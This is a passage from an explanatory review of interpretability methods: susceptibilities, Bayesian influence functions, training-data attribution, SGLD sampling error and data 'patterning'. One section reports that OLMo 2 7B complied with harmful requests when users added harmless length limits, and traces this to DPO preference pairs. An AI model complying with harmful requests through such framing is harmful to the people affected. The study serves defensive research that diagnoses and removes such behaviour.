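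The clusters held together fairly well in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same cluster still tended to be neighbours, while random groups of tokens did not. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect real patterns in the text, but weaker evidence about the internals of any one model, because all the models were trained on the same text.

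When Gordon and colleagues ran a new search on the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably have more structure than Pythia-14M, so the method seems to be missing some of it. They suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models, that distances between tokens may be noisier, or that responses to many more patterns may make the clusters harder to separate. Cost is less of an obstacle so far. Each head needs its own set of draws, but Baker and colleagues put the cost of analysing one checkpoint at about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

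### What a susceptibility cannot show

A head can respond strongly to individual tokens and still have a susceptibility near zero, because its positive and negative responses can cancel out. For one head in the small transformer, the positive per-token susceptibilities on general web text added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. Web text is also a large part of the Pile, which the network trains on, so adding more of it barely changes the training data. A head may therefore have a larger susceptibility to one dataset than to another only because the first is less like the training data.

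A susceptibility also doesn't show how a head works. Researchers often test a head's role by switching it off and measuring how much the loss rises. Baker and colleagues compared this rise with susceptibilities for two heads on two datasets and found almost no correlation. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and the direct effect of a head's output on the probability of each token. They argue that susceptibilities must contain information that the other methods miss. They may be right, but "expression" and "suppression" are still names for covariances, and researchers need other experiments to find out what the head computes.

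The method also can't reveal responses to kinds of data missing from the probe set. If a model behaves badly only on some rare kind of input, and the probe data has no examples of it, the matrix will have no row that could show this. More broadly, the approach assumes that patterns in the posterior's responses correspond to the algorithms a network has learnt. The induction circuit supports this assumption in one small case.

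Finally, a susceptibility describes how the posterior near one set of trained weights would respond to a tiny shift in the data, but a designer who chooses new data will retrain the network. None of the language-model experiments above tested whether retraining has the effect that the susceptibilities suggest. Such a test matters a great deal for running the calculation backwards to choose data for a desired response.

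### Testing a prediction by retraining

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, using percolation, a standard model in physics, instead of language. Each square of a 16-by-16 grid is occupied with probability *h*, and the grid percolates if a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. They trained a transformer with 14.8 million parameters to predict percolating grids one square at a time, with *h* spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.6.

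Here the data distribution already has a natural dial to turn. Raising *h* makes grids with more occupied squares more common, and differentiating the loss gives

dL_h/d*h* = Cov_x(*K*, ℓ) / (*h*(1 − *h*))

where *K* is the number of occupied squares in grid *x* and ℓ is the loss on that grid. Putting this in place of ΔL in the earlier formula gives the susceptibility to *h*. It contains one covariance inside another, the inner one over grids and the outer one over weights.

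When the observable was the loss at each *h*, the overall susceptibility was negative for *h* below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero as the network learnt to handle the whole range. This pattern had little to do with percolation, because most squares don't affect whether a path exists. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the contribution of critical squares, which are those that must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the squares the network has already seen. This contribution was positive throughout and largest at low *h*. They took this to mean that grids with low *h* make percolation easier to learn.

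To check, they retrained the network on mixtures weighted towards low or high *h*. They gave each network half a grid to complete and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster in the result. As predicted, networks trained on more low-*h* grids learnt to produce tall clusters faster, and those trained on more high-*h* grids learnt more slowly.

This is the most useful result of the group for anyone who wants to choose training data, because the measurement led to a correct decision about data. But it is a single prediction about one adjustable number in an artificial task, and it concerned how fast a network would learn, not which of two solutions it would end up with. Hitchcock and colleagues also compared the susceptibility with simpler quantities. The loss and the size of its gradient did not give the right answer. A measure of how well the gradient at each *h* lined up with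 the gradient for critical squares ordered the values of *h* consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning to percolate.

In a second experiment, a transformer with about 433,000 parameters learnt to predict the motion of 64 particles in a box. This data has no obvious quantity to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by giving more weight to states with larger total collision forces. Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads was positive, meaning that more collisions would raise their expected loss. It then turned negative just as the network's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat over the same period, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the change.

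## Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Susceptibilities connect training data to parts of a network, but someone who has just seen a model behave badly will usually want to know which training examples caused the behaviour. Researchers call this problem training data attribution, and they usually state it as a counterfactual question: how would the model's output have changed if one example had been given slightly more or less weight in training?

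The obvious way to measure how a training example affects a model's behaviour is to remove the example and train again. This takes a training run for every example, and the results are noisy because even two runs on identical data can differ. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of this kind on the language model GPT-2 small, which took 2,550 training runs for only 50 examples because the researchers repeated it with 50 random seeds. Attribution methods try to predict the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

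### The classical influence function

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Let ℓ_i(*w*) be the loss on training example *i*, and suppose that training has found weights *w*\* that minimise the sum of these losses. Now give example *i* a weight of 1 + *t* in the sum, so that *t* = −1 removes it. The minimum moves, and the value of any observable φ(*w*) moves with it. (Here φ is an observable, not the prior.) The observable is normally the loss on a test example. Its rate of change at *t* = 0 is the influence of example *i*:

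IF(*i*, φ) = −∇φ(*w*\*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i(*w*\*)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ_i gives the direction in which the loss on example *i* rises fastest, and extra weight on the example pushes the network the opposite way. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, describes how strongly the other data resists a push in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse converts the push into a movement of the weights, and the gradient ∇φ converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

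For example, suppose a model is a single number *w*, the training data is 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on a data point *z* is ½(*w* − *z*)². The best *w* is the mean, 3. For the data point 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 4, so extra weight on it raises *w* at a rate of ¾. If the test value is 5, the test loss is 2 and its gradient is −2, so the influence is −1.5. Removing the 6 should raise the test loss by 1.5, to 3.5. In fact, the mean falls to 2 and the test loss rises to 4.5. The prediction has the right sign but is too small, because removing one of four data points is not a small change.

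### Why neural networks break the formula

This argument needs H to have an inverse, which it has only if the total loss curves upwards in every direction at *w*\*. In the earlier model *y* = *a* · *b* · *x* with a true slope of 2, moving along the curve of best settings doesn't change the loss, so H has no inverse. Neural networks have many directions like this, in which the loss stays flat, and their training often stops before it reaches a minimum. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 14 million weights has an H with nearly 200 trillion entries.

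The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry of H so that H can be inverted. Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that influence scores for neural networks are better understood as estimates of how the trained model would respond if an example received more weight. They don't directly predict the result of retraining without that example.

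Several methods avoid working with the full H, which is very large. GradSim drops H and takes the dot product of the two gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and makes a rough correction for curvature. EK-FAC, a leading approximation for large models, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with a product of two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, and that more data cannot remove the error caused by forcing H into this form.

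### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

Kreer and colleagues, three of whom worked at Timaeus, avoid H altogether. They replace the single best setting *w*\* with the local posterior around it, and consider how the posterior average of φ changes when example *i* gets more weight. By the same argument as for susceptibilities, this rate is a covariance, which they call the Bayesian influence function (BIF):

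BIF(*i*, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ)

They estimate it from SGLD draws, recording the loss on every training and test example at each draw. If the losses on training example *i* and a test example tend to rise together, giving *i* more weight should lower the test loss.

In the four-number example with a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 3 with variance ¼, and the Bayesian influence is −1.53. The classical influence accounts for −1.5 of this, and the remaining −0.03 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula ignores. Kreer and colleagues show that the classical influence is the leading term of the Bayesian influence for regular models in general, and that the damped version is the leading term for the local posterior. Their derivation treats the posterior as a bell curve, which they acknowledge is wrong for neural networks. It gives a reason to expect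 the two methods to agree roughly, but doesn't show which to trust when they disagree.

Researchers tested the BIF with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They retrained a network on 100 random subsets of the data, predicted the test losses for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its examples, and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

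The formula, as Kreer and colleagues write it, ranks the test examples within each subset. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) instead ranks the subsets for each test example, so the two kinds of score are not interchangeable. The second ranking is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it compares the effects of different training data on the same behaviour.

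On ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the BIF and EK-FAC did about equally well, and both beat TRAK and GradSim. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC with a small pool of training images and slightly worse with a large one. EK-FAC was about five times faster. The comparison is imperfect because the network that supplied the influence scores had trained for eight passes through the data and the retrained networks for only one.

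The scores also varied substantially between five repeats of the whole experiment, although the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim agreed with one another within each repeat. Kreer and colleagues think this means either that the LDS is unreliable or that influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. The second possibility would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to use influence functions to choose training data.

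The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the only language model they retrained, on Wikipedia text. The BIF had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, which ignores curvature completely. Each score had a standard deviation above 0.1, and the BIF's was the best from a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling and expect better samplers to close it.

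The BIF's clearest advantage is speed on large models. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 test prompts across the Pythia family, and for the largest models the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. Most of EK-FAC's computation is a fitting step whose results researchers can reuse for later queries, so the advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Kreer and colleagues didn't retrain any models at this scale, so the comparison doesn't show whether the BIF's scores were accurate.

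The BIF can also compute the influence of each token on every other token from the same draws. In Pythia-2.8B, this linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". These links are plausible, but they aren't evidence about what retraining would do.

### One formula, two uses

Influence scores can be computed for any two inputs, not just a training example and a test example. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compute the covariance between the losses on two inputs, which is the BIF with its sign reversed. They interpret a high covariance as evidence that the network processes the two inputs in similar ways.

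They first trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero. The theory predicts this if the network solves the tasks with separate parts, but nobody had established that it does. They then mapped 10,000 images using the loss kernel of Inception-v1, an image classifier. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed their own regions.

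The BIF and the per-token susceptibility from the last section are also close relatives:

| Measure | Formula | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian influence | −Cov(φ, ℓ_i) | φ is the loss on a test example |
| Susceptibility of a component | −Cov(*A*, ℓ_i − L) | *A* is the rise in overall loss when only that component's weights vary |

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) presents susceptibilities and the BIF as the same calculation with different observables. A susceptibility has an extra −L because it describes replacing some of the existing data, while the BIF describes adding weight to one example and leaving the rest alone. The boundary between the two isn't strict. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used losses on a benchmark as observables and traced a side effect of its intervention to a small class of training pairs.

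With this shared formula, a designer could measure how one change to the data affects both behaviour and internal structure, using the same draws for both where the same weights vary.

### Do the scores find the right data?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions against data they knew mattered. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained it. Where only the model trained on the full data had learnt the pattern or fact, they checked whether the highest-scoring sentences were ones that contained it. They tested GradSim, TrackStar (a relative of TRAK) and K-FAC (EK-FAC without its final correction), but not the BIF.

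On average the scores favoured the right sentences, but the success rate varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search achieved 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the highest-scoring sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, so the model's knowledge of those facts may not have depended on a distinct set of sentences that any method could recover. Sindlinger and colleagues also used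 a single random seed, and they tested whether scores find relevant data but not whether they predict how much removing it would affect the model.

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to measure. For reflexives, the scores worked only when Sindlinger and colleagues compared the correct sentence with an incorrect one, and an investigator may not have such a pair. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that, with deliberately corrupted data, the best observable for finding wrong answers was not the best one for finding explanations that didn't match the answers, even with the same model and training set.

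### A harmful behaviour traced to its data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, usually refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The behaviour appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted answer in a pair over the rejected one.

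They ran both answers in each training pair through the model as it was before DPO, and subtracted its average internal activity on the rejected answer from that on the accepted one. They also subtracted its average activity on refusals from that on harmful answers, then ranked the training pairs by how closely their differences aligned with this one. They used this ranking instead of influence functions. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it. An earlier clustering of the same kind of differences had revealed the behaviour.

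Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model after either removing the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels. The model without any intervention gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time on their test prompts. These are the rates after retraining:

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
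| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity rating by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

This is good evidence that the data caused the behaviour. The gradient method, an approximation to influence functions, also found much of that data, but removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, made its result worse. Switching 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate to 4.96%, so some of the improvement from switching didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with internal activity, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The experiment covers one behaviour in one family of models, partly because few developers release the data and checkpoints that such a test needs.

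Here the fix was fairly obvious once the bad pairs were found. Choosing data to produce a new behaviour is harder, and a ranking of past examples may not be enough. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that have influenced a model most so far need not be the best ones to train it on next.

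## How reliable the sampling estimates are

Researchers calculate LLCs, susceptibilities and Bayesian influences from averages over the local posterior. Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate them with SGLD. Kreer and colleagues attributed the BIF's poor performance on language to the sampling, and the same errors could affect every other measurement in the programme.

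### How SGLD works

The local posterior around trained weights *w*\* is

p(*w*) ∝ exp( −*n*β · L_n(*w*) − (γ/2) · |*w* − *w*\*|² )

Here L_n is the average loss on the *n* training examples. The product *n*β sets how strongly the posterior favours a low loss, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly it favours staying near *w*\*. To draw from this distribution, SGLD repeatedly replaces the current weights *w* with new weights *w*′:

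*w*′ = *w* − (ε/2) · [ *n*β · ∇L_m(*w*) + γ · (*w* − *w*\*) ] + √ε · η

The first term in the bracket moves the weights downhill on the loss of a random minibatch of *m* examples, and the second pulls them back towards *w*\*. The last term adds new random noise, with η drawn from a bell curve of variance 1 for each weight. The downhill movement scales with the step size ε, and the noise scales with √ε. If the steps are small enough, the weights then visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. One run of this process is called a chain, and the weights that researchers record along it are called draws.

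The LLC estimate compares the average loss of the draws with the loss at the trained weights:

λ̂ = *n*β · ( ⟨L_n(*w*)⟩ − L_n(*w*\*) )

Lau and colleagues introduced this estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapting an earlier formula of Watanabe's.

These settings come from two papers on patterning. Wang and Murfet used the first two sets. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used the third on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters.

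| Setting | Small language model | Bracket task | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*β | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| γ | 300 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Step size ε | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.0000001 |
| Chains | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Draws per chain | 300 | 5,000 | 100, taken 30 steps apart |

No theory tells researchers which values to use, and the choice can matter a great deal.

### Steps that are too large, chains that are too short

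We can see why in a model with a single weight, where every average has an exact formula. The loss is ½*k*·*w*², with its minimum at *w*\* = 0. The curvature *k* is large when the loss rises steeply. Before adding noise, each SGLD step multiplies *w* by 1 − ε(*n*β*k* + γ)/2. If ε(*n*β*k* + γ) is greater than 4, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, and the chain diverges.

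With the settings for the small language model, sampling becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds about 430. Curvature varies across a network's many directions, and one steep direction is enough to make a chain unstable. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet found that larger steps made instability more likely, so they chose a very small step and took many more draws. The curvature limit was then about 13,000, whereas the step size from the language experiment would have given a limit of about 130.

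A chain can also give wrong estimates without diverging. In the one-weight model, the variance of the draws is too large by a factor of 1 / (1 − ε(*n*β*k* + γ)/4). At half the step size that causes divergence, the variance and the LLC estimate are both double what they should be. At a tenth of that step size, both are still 11% too high. Taking more draws doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the step size.

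Smaller steps also make the chain explore more slowly. In a nearly flat direction, only the localisation term pulls the weights back, and the effect of the starting point fades over roughly 2/(εγ) steps. This is 22 steps for the small language model and 1,333 for the bracket task. If each draw is one step, the language chains are about 14 times this length and the bracket chains less than 4 times. The bracket chains therefore explore their flat directions less thoroughly, despite having far more draws.

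For language, Wang and Murfet used steps about a third as large as in the earlier work on the same network, and about three times as many draws. They describe this, fairly, as sampling the same process at a higher time resolution. The change reduces the error from large steps but doesn't let the chains explore for longer. Running several chains helps to reveal problems, but the chains usually all start at *w*\*, so they can agree only because none has moved far.

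For Gemma, Wang and colleagues used a version of SGLD that gives each weight its own step size. It divides ε by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, plus a small constant. Weights with steep gradients take shorter steps and weights with shallow gradients take longer ones, which eases the conflict between stability and exploration. (The step size in the table is the value before this division, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.)

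### Noise from minibatches and from few draws

Each SGLD step uses the gradient on a minibatch, which differs randomly from the gradient on all the data. This adds noise that the formula for the local posterior doesn't include. The ratio of this noise's variance to that of the noise SGLD adds on purpose is proportional to the step size ε, so the minibatch noise becomes negligible only when the steps are very small.

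Minibatches also affect the losses that go into the covariances. The susceptibilities of one observable should average zero over the training set, because the losses on individual examples average to the overall loss. In the Gemma experiment they didn't, because Wang and colleagues estimated the losses from minibatches. They used the susceptibilities to calculate a weight for each training example. These weights should have averaged 1, but one set averaged 0.97 and another 0.82. The researchers rescaled the weights to correct the total, but this can't correct errors in the weights of individual examples.

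The number of draws limits precision too. Four chains of 100 draws give 400 draws. If these were independent, the random error in a correlation close to zero would be about 0.05. Successive draws from a chain resemble each other, so the real error is probably larger. An example with only a weak effect on the observable may get a susceptibility with the wrong sign. Because every example shares the same draws, an unusual set of draws distorts all the susceptibilities.

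### Localisation can decide the answer

Suppose that the sampler works perfectly. In the one-weight model, the local posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(*n*β*k* + γ), and the LLC estimate is exactly

λ̂ = ½ · *n*β*k* / (*n*β*k* + γ)

The true LLC is ½ for any positive curvature. The estimate is close to ½ only if *n*β*k* is much larger than γ. Otherwise the localisation term keeps the draws so close to *w*\* that their loss is barely higher than the loss at *w*\*.

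This can reverse a comparison between two solutions. Imagine that solution A has ten directions with curvature 1, and solution B has five directions with curvature 100. In all other directions the loss is flat. A's true LLC is 5 and B's is 2.5, so A is the more complex. With *n*β = 30, a perfect sampler would give these estimates:

| Localisation γ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
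| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| 300 | 0.45 | 2.27 |

The last row has the same *n*β and γ as the experiments on the small language model, and B appears to be five times as complex as A. Using the same settings for both solutions therefore doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right, and researchers need to vary γ to check whether it changes. Real networks don't have such tidy curvatures, so this example doesn't show that any published comparison is wrong.

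Weak localisation can also make the estimate unreliable. If γ is too small, the chain may drift away from *w*\* into a region with a different solution, and the average then no longer describes the trained network.

### Negative estimates

A true LLC can't be negative, because tightening the tolerance on the loss can't increase the volume of acceptable weights. But the estimate is negative whenever the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the trained weights. This can easily happen, because the theory treats *w*\* as a minimum but training usually stops before reaching one. In their primer *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet acknowledge this gap and say it is common to all applications of singular learning theory to neural networks.

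If the loss near *w*\* is a straight slope of steepness *g* in some direction, the draws drift downhill and that direction contributes −(*n*β)²*g*²/γ to the estimate. A slope of 0.1 contributes −0.03 with the settings for the small language model and −0.2 with those for the bracket task. A researcher can tell from a negative total that something is wrong. But if the other directions contribute enough to keep the total positive, the estimate is too low with no visible sign of the error.

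### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to test a sampler is to run it on a model whose LLC mathematicians have already worked out. Deep linear networks are the standard choice. Their layers only multiply by matrices, so the whole network computes a linear function, but they are still singular. The smallest example is *y* = *a* · *b* · *x*. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland used them in *From Global to Local*, a 2025 benchmark for local posterior samplers. Wang and colleagues took the sampler for their Gemma experiment from that paper.

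Such tests are valuable because the usual proofs that SGLD converges probably don't apply to neural networks. The proofs make assumptions about the shape of the loss that singular models likely violate. Wang and colleagues write that the relationship between their samples and the local posterior is "not under good theoretical control".

An accurate sampler can still give an inaccurate LLC estimate, even in a deep linear network. For example, the model *y* = *a* · *b* · *x* with a true slope of 0 has a loss of *a*²*b*². The loss is lowest along the lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, and the LLC where they cross is ½. With a uniform prior on *a* and *b* between −1 and 1 and no localisation, exact averages give an estimate of 0.31 when *n*β is 30, 0.41 when it is 10,000 and still only 0.44 when it is a million. The shortfall comes from the ln ln *n* term in the free energy, which the estimator doesn't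 separate from the LLC. A benchmark therefore has to distinguish sampling errors from errors that would remain with perfect samples.

Baker and colleagues made some simpler checks on the small language model. Susceptibilities varied substantially between heads and datasets and had very little correlation with the loss on each token, so they contain information that the loss does not. These checks can't establish that the draws came from the right distribution, because a badly tuned sampler could also produce varied numbers unrelated to the loss.

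### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Elliott and Murfet's primer describes three approximations researchers make when they calculate a susceptibility. The theory uses the posterior for the whole data distribution, but researchers only have a finite dataset. For a single attention head, they also sample with the other weights frozen. Finally, they estimate the averages from SGLD draws instead of calculating them exactly.

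*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that estimating the susceptibility from a finite dataset, in place of the full data distribution, is consistent (the chance of an error larger than any fixed size goes to zero) and asymptotically unbiased (the average error goes to zero). Both results hold in the limit where *n*β grows without bound while β shrinks to zero, so the dataset size *n* has to grow faster than 1/β. The theorem covers singular models and a wide class of observables, including those for single heads.

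This theorem is useful, but it applies to exact averages over the posterior, so it doesn't cover errors from SGLD. It also doesn't give the size of the error for a particular dataset. The Gemma experiment used *n* = 74,508 and *n*β = 300, so β was about 0.004. Watanabe's original formula, β = 1/ln *n*, would make *n*β about 6,600 for the same dataset. Nobody knows whether 300 is large enough for the theorem to be a good guide.

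A developer who only wants to reweight an existing dataset doesn't need the theorem. The primer shows that, for a fixed dataset of any size, the covariance formula gives the exact rate at which the posterior average changes as the examples are reweighted. She still needs accurate samples, and she still has to assume that retraining will behave like the posterior.

### Relative values and larger models

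Absolute susceptibilities aren't available for single heads, because freezing the other weights multiplies each head's susceptibilities by an unknown constant that differs from head to head. The usual rescaling of each head's values removes this constant, so researchers can say which tokens a head responds to most, but not whether one head responds more strongly overall than another.

There is some evidence that these relative patterns persist when the sampler settings change. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, the second component explained 2.62% of the variance in the small network's susceptibilities. With smaller steps and more draws, Wang and Murfet got 2.24% for the same network, and the component still separated induction patterns from other tokens. The two analyses may not have used the same tokens, so the sampler settings may not explain the whole difference. A better test would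 vary *n*β, γ and ε separately and measure how much the order of the tokens changes.

There is less evidence for rankings between whole solutions. Wang and Murfet compared LLCs in networks trained on the bracket task, and retraining on altered data then shifted the mix of solutions in the intended direction. This suggests that the estimates contained information about which data favoured which solution. But they had selected their 30 networks from 270, partly because SGLD was reasonably stable on them, so the experiment can't show how often the method would work on unscreened networks.

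Success on toy models may not carry over to large ones. Deep linear networks have no attention heads and compute only linear functions, so their loss landscapes could be much easier to sample. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) estimates LLCs for models with billions of parameters and connects the LLC to how far a model can be compressed. The calculation is therefore feasible at that size, but no one has an exact LLC for such a model to check the estimates against. A link with compressibility would make the estimates useful even if their absolute values were wrong.

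Sampling may also get harder as models grow. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in larger Pythia models than in the smallest one, and they listed poor sampling as a possible cause. In the Gemma experiment, the localisation was so strong that a weight in a flat direction would typically move only about 0.0045 from its trained value, compared with 0.06 in the small language model. Samples that close to *w*\* might miss structure that appears only when the weights change more.

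### What the estimates cost

Wang and Murfet measured the compute they used in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one sample. They counted a backward pass, which calculates the gradient, as three forward passes.

| Task | Forward passes | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small language model | 15 million | 1 |
| Susceptibilities for one checkpoint | 40 million | about 3 times |
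| Susceptibilities for the induction experiment | 7.7 billion | about 500 times |

Most of the computation goes into calculating the loss on every sample of interest at every draw, rather than moving the weights. The induction experiment, which changed how much the network learnt from repeated sequences, needed a susceptibility for every token in its training data and every head. To save time and computation, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on only enough data for about 4,000 training steps, then trained on that data repeatedly for about 20,000 steps.

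The Gemma experiment took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, which are among Nvidia's most powerful. Its 400 draws required computing the loss on nearly 30 million training pairs in total, not counting the benchmark questions. An AI company can afford that, but it would be expensive to repeat the measurement with different sampler settings, which is the most obvious way to check whether the results depend on them.

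Wang and Murfet expect measuring susceptibilities to take less compute relative to training as models grow. Training compute rises with the square of model size when developers increase the data in proportion, while the compute for measuring susceptibilities with a fixed number of samples and heads rises only linearly. For a model ten times larger, training would take 100 times as much compute, and measuring the susceptibilities for one checkpoint would take only ten times as much, or about 0.3 of the compute used for training.

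This argument works for analysing a checkpoint, but less well for choosing training data. If a designer wants a weight for every training example, the number of samples to measure grows with the dataset, so the measurements still take hundreds of times as much compute as training. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities from a smaller set of measurements. That would take much less compute, but the second model would learn from estimates that already contain the sampler's errors.

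## Turning measurements into training data

A susceptibility estimates how a network would respond if its training data changed. A designer has the opposite problem of finding data that will produce a desired response. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues called this task "learning to write", and Wang and Murfet describe it in *Patterning* as the dual of interpretability. They borrowed the word "patterning" from developmental biology and chip-making, where controlled outside signals imprint a structure on an embryo or a material.

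Elliott and Murfet treat reading and writing as two uses of a single matrix of susceptibilities. Multiplying a change in the data by this matrix predicts the change in the network. Writing starts with a desired change in the network and solves for the change in the data that is predicted to produce it.

### Solving for the data

Give the matrix χ one row for each observable and one column for each training example. (This is the response matrix from earlier, turned on its side.) Let dh be a list of small changes to the examples' weights in the data, and dμ the resulting changes in the observables' posterior averages. Linear response gives

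dμ = χ · dh

apart from the constant factor *n*β, which only affects the units. The designer chooses a target for dμ and solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different values of dh would hit the target. Wang and Murfet take the smallest, measured by its sum of squares. This is a sensible choice because linear response holds only for small shifts.

To find the smallest solution, split any candidate dh into a weighted sum of the rows of χ and a remainder at right angles to every row. The remainder doesn't affect the observables and only makes dh larger, so the smallest solution has no remainder. It must therefore have the form dh = χᵀ · c, with one coefficient in c for each observable. Substituting this into the first equation gives χχᵀ · c = dμ, and so

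dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ · dμ_target = χ† · dμ_target

The matrix χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ. The formula with (χχᵀ)⁻¹ works when no row of χ is a linear combination of the others, but the pseudo-inverse is defined in every case. Wang and Murfet call this result the fundamental equation of patterning.

The bracket task is a good small example. Its two solutions are Nested, which checks the nesting, and Equal-Count, which only compares the totals. Both fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior favours whichever has the lower LLC. A designer who wants Nested should therefore try to lower its LLC by some small amount ε and raise Equal-Count's by the same amount. Suppose there are just three training examples, with these made-up susceptibilities:

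| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of Nested's LLC | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Susceptibility of Equal-Count's LLC | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Change in weight | −0.5ε | +0.5ε | 0 |

Here χχᵀ has rows (5, 1) and (1, 5). Its inverse is 1/24 times the matrix with rows (5, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the inverse by the target (−ε, +ε) gives the coefficients (−ε/4, +ε/4), so dh = ε · (−0.5, +0.5, 0). As a check, Nested's LLC changes by 2 · (−0.5ε) = −ε and Equal-Count's by 2 · 0.5ε = +ε. Example 3 keeps its old weight because it affects both solutions equally. The changes ε · (0, 1, −1) would also produce the target, but their sum of squares is four times as large.

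Each change in the table is proportional to the difference between an example's two susceptibilities, which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. They derive the same rule for two rows of equal length at right angles, but their general formula gives it whenever the lengths are equal, as they are here. The designer can measure each example's susceptibility in a network of each kind, and add weight to the examples that raise the unwanted solution's LLC more than the wanted one's.

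The equation gives the direction in which to change the weights, but the designer has to choose how large the change should be. Elliott and Murfet write the final weight of example *i* as 1 + α · s_i, where s_i is the calculated change and α is a strength that the designer tunes by trial and error. If α is too large, some weights become negative. In the three-example case, ε = 3 would give Example 1 a weight of −0.5, and training would then push the network to do worse on it.

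### Targets that data can't reach

Each mode in the singular value decomposition of χ pairs a data pattern with an observable pattern and has a singular value σ. Reweighting the data along the data pattern moves the observables σ times as far along the observable pattern. The pseudo-inverse reverses this by dividing by σ for each mode. If the target change is a single mode's observable pattern, the required reweighting is that mode's data pattern divided by σ.

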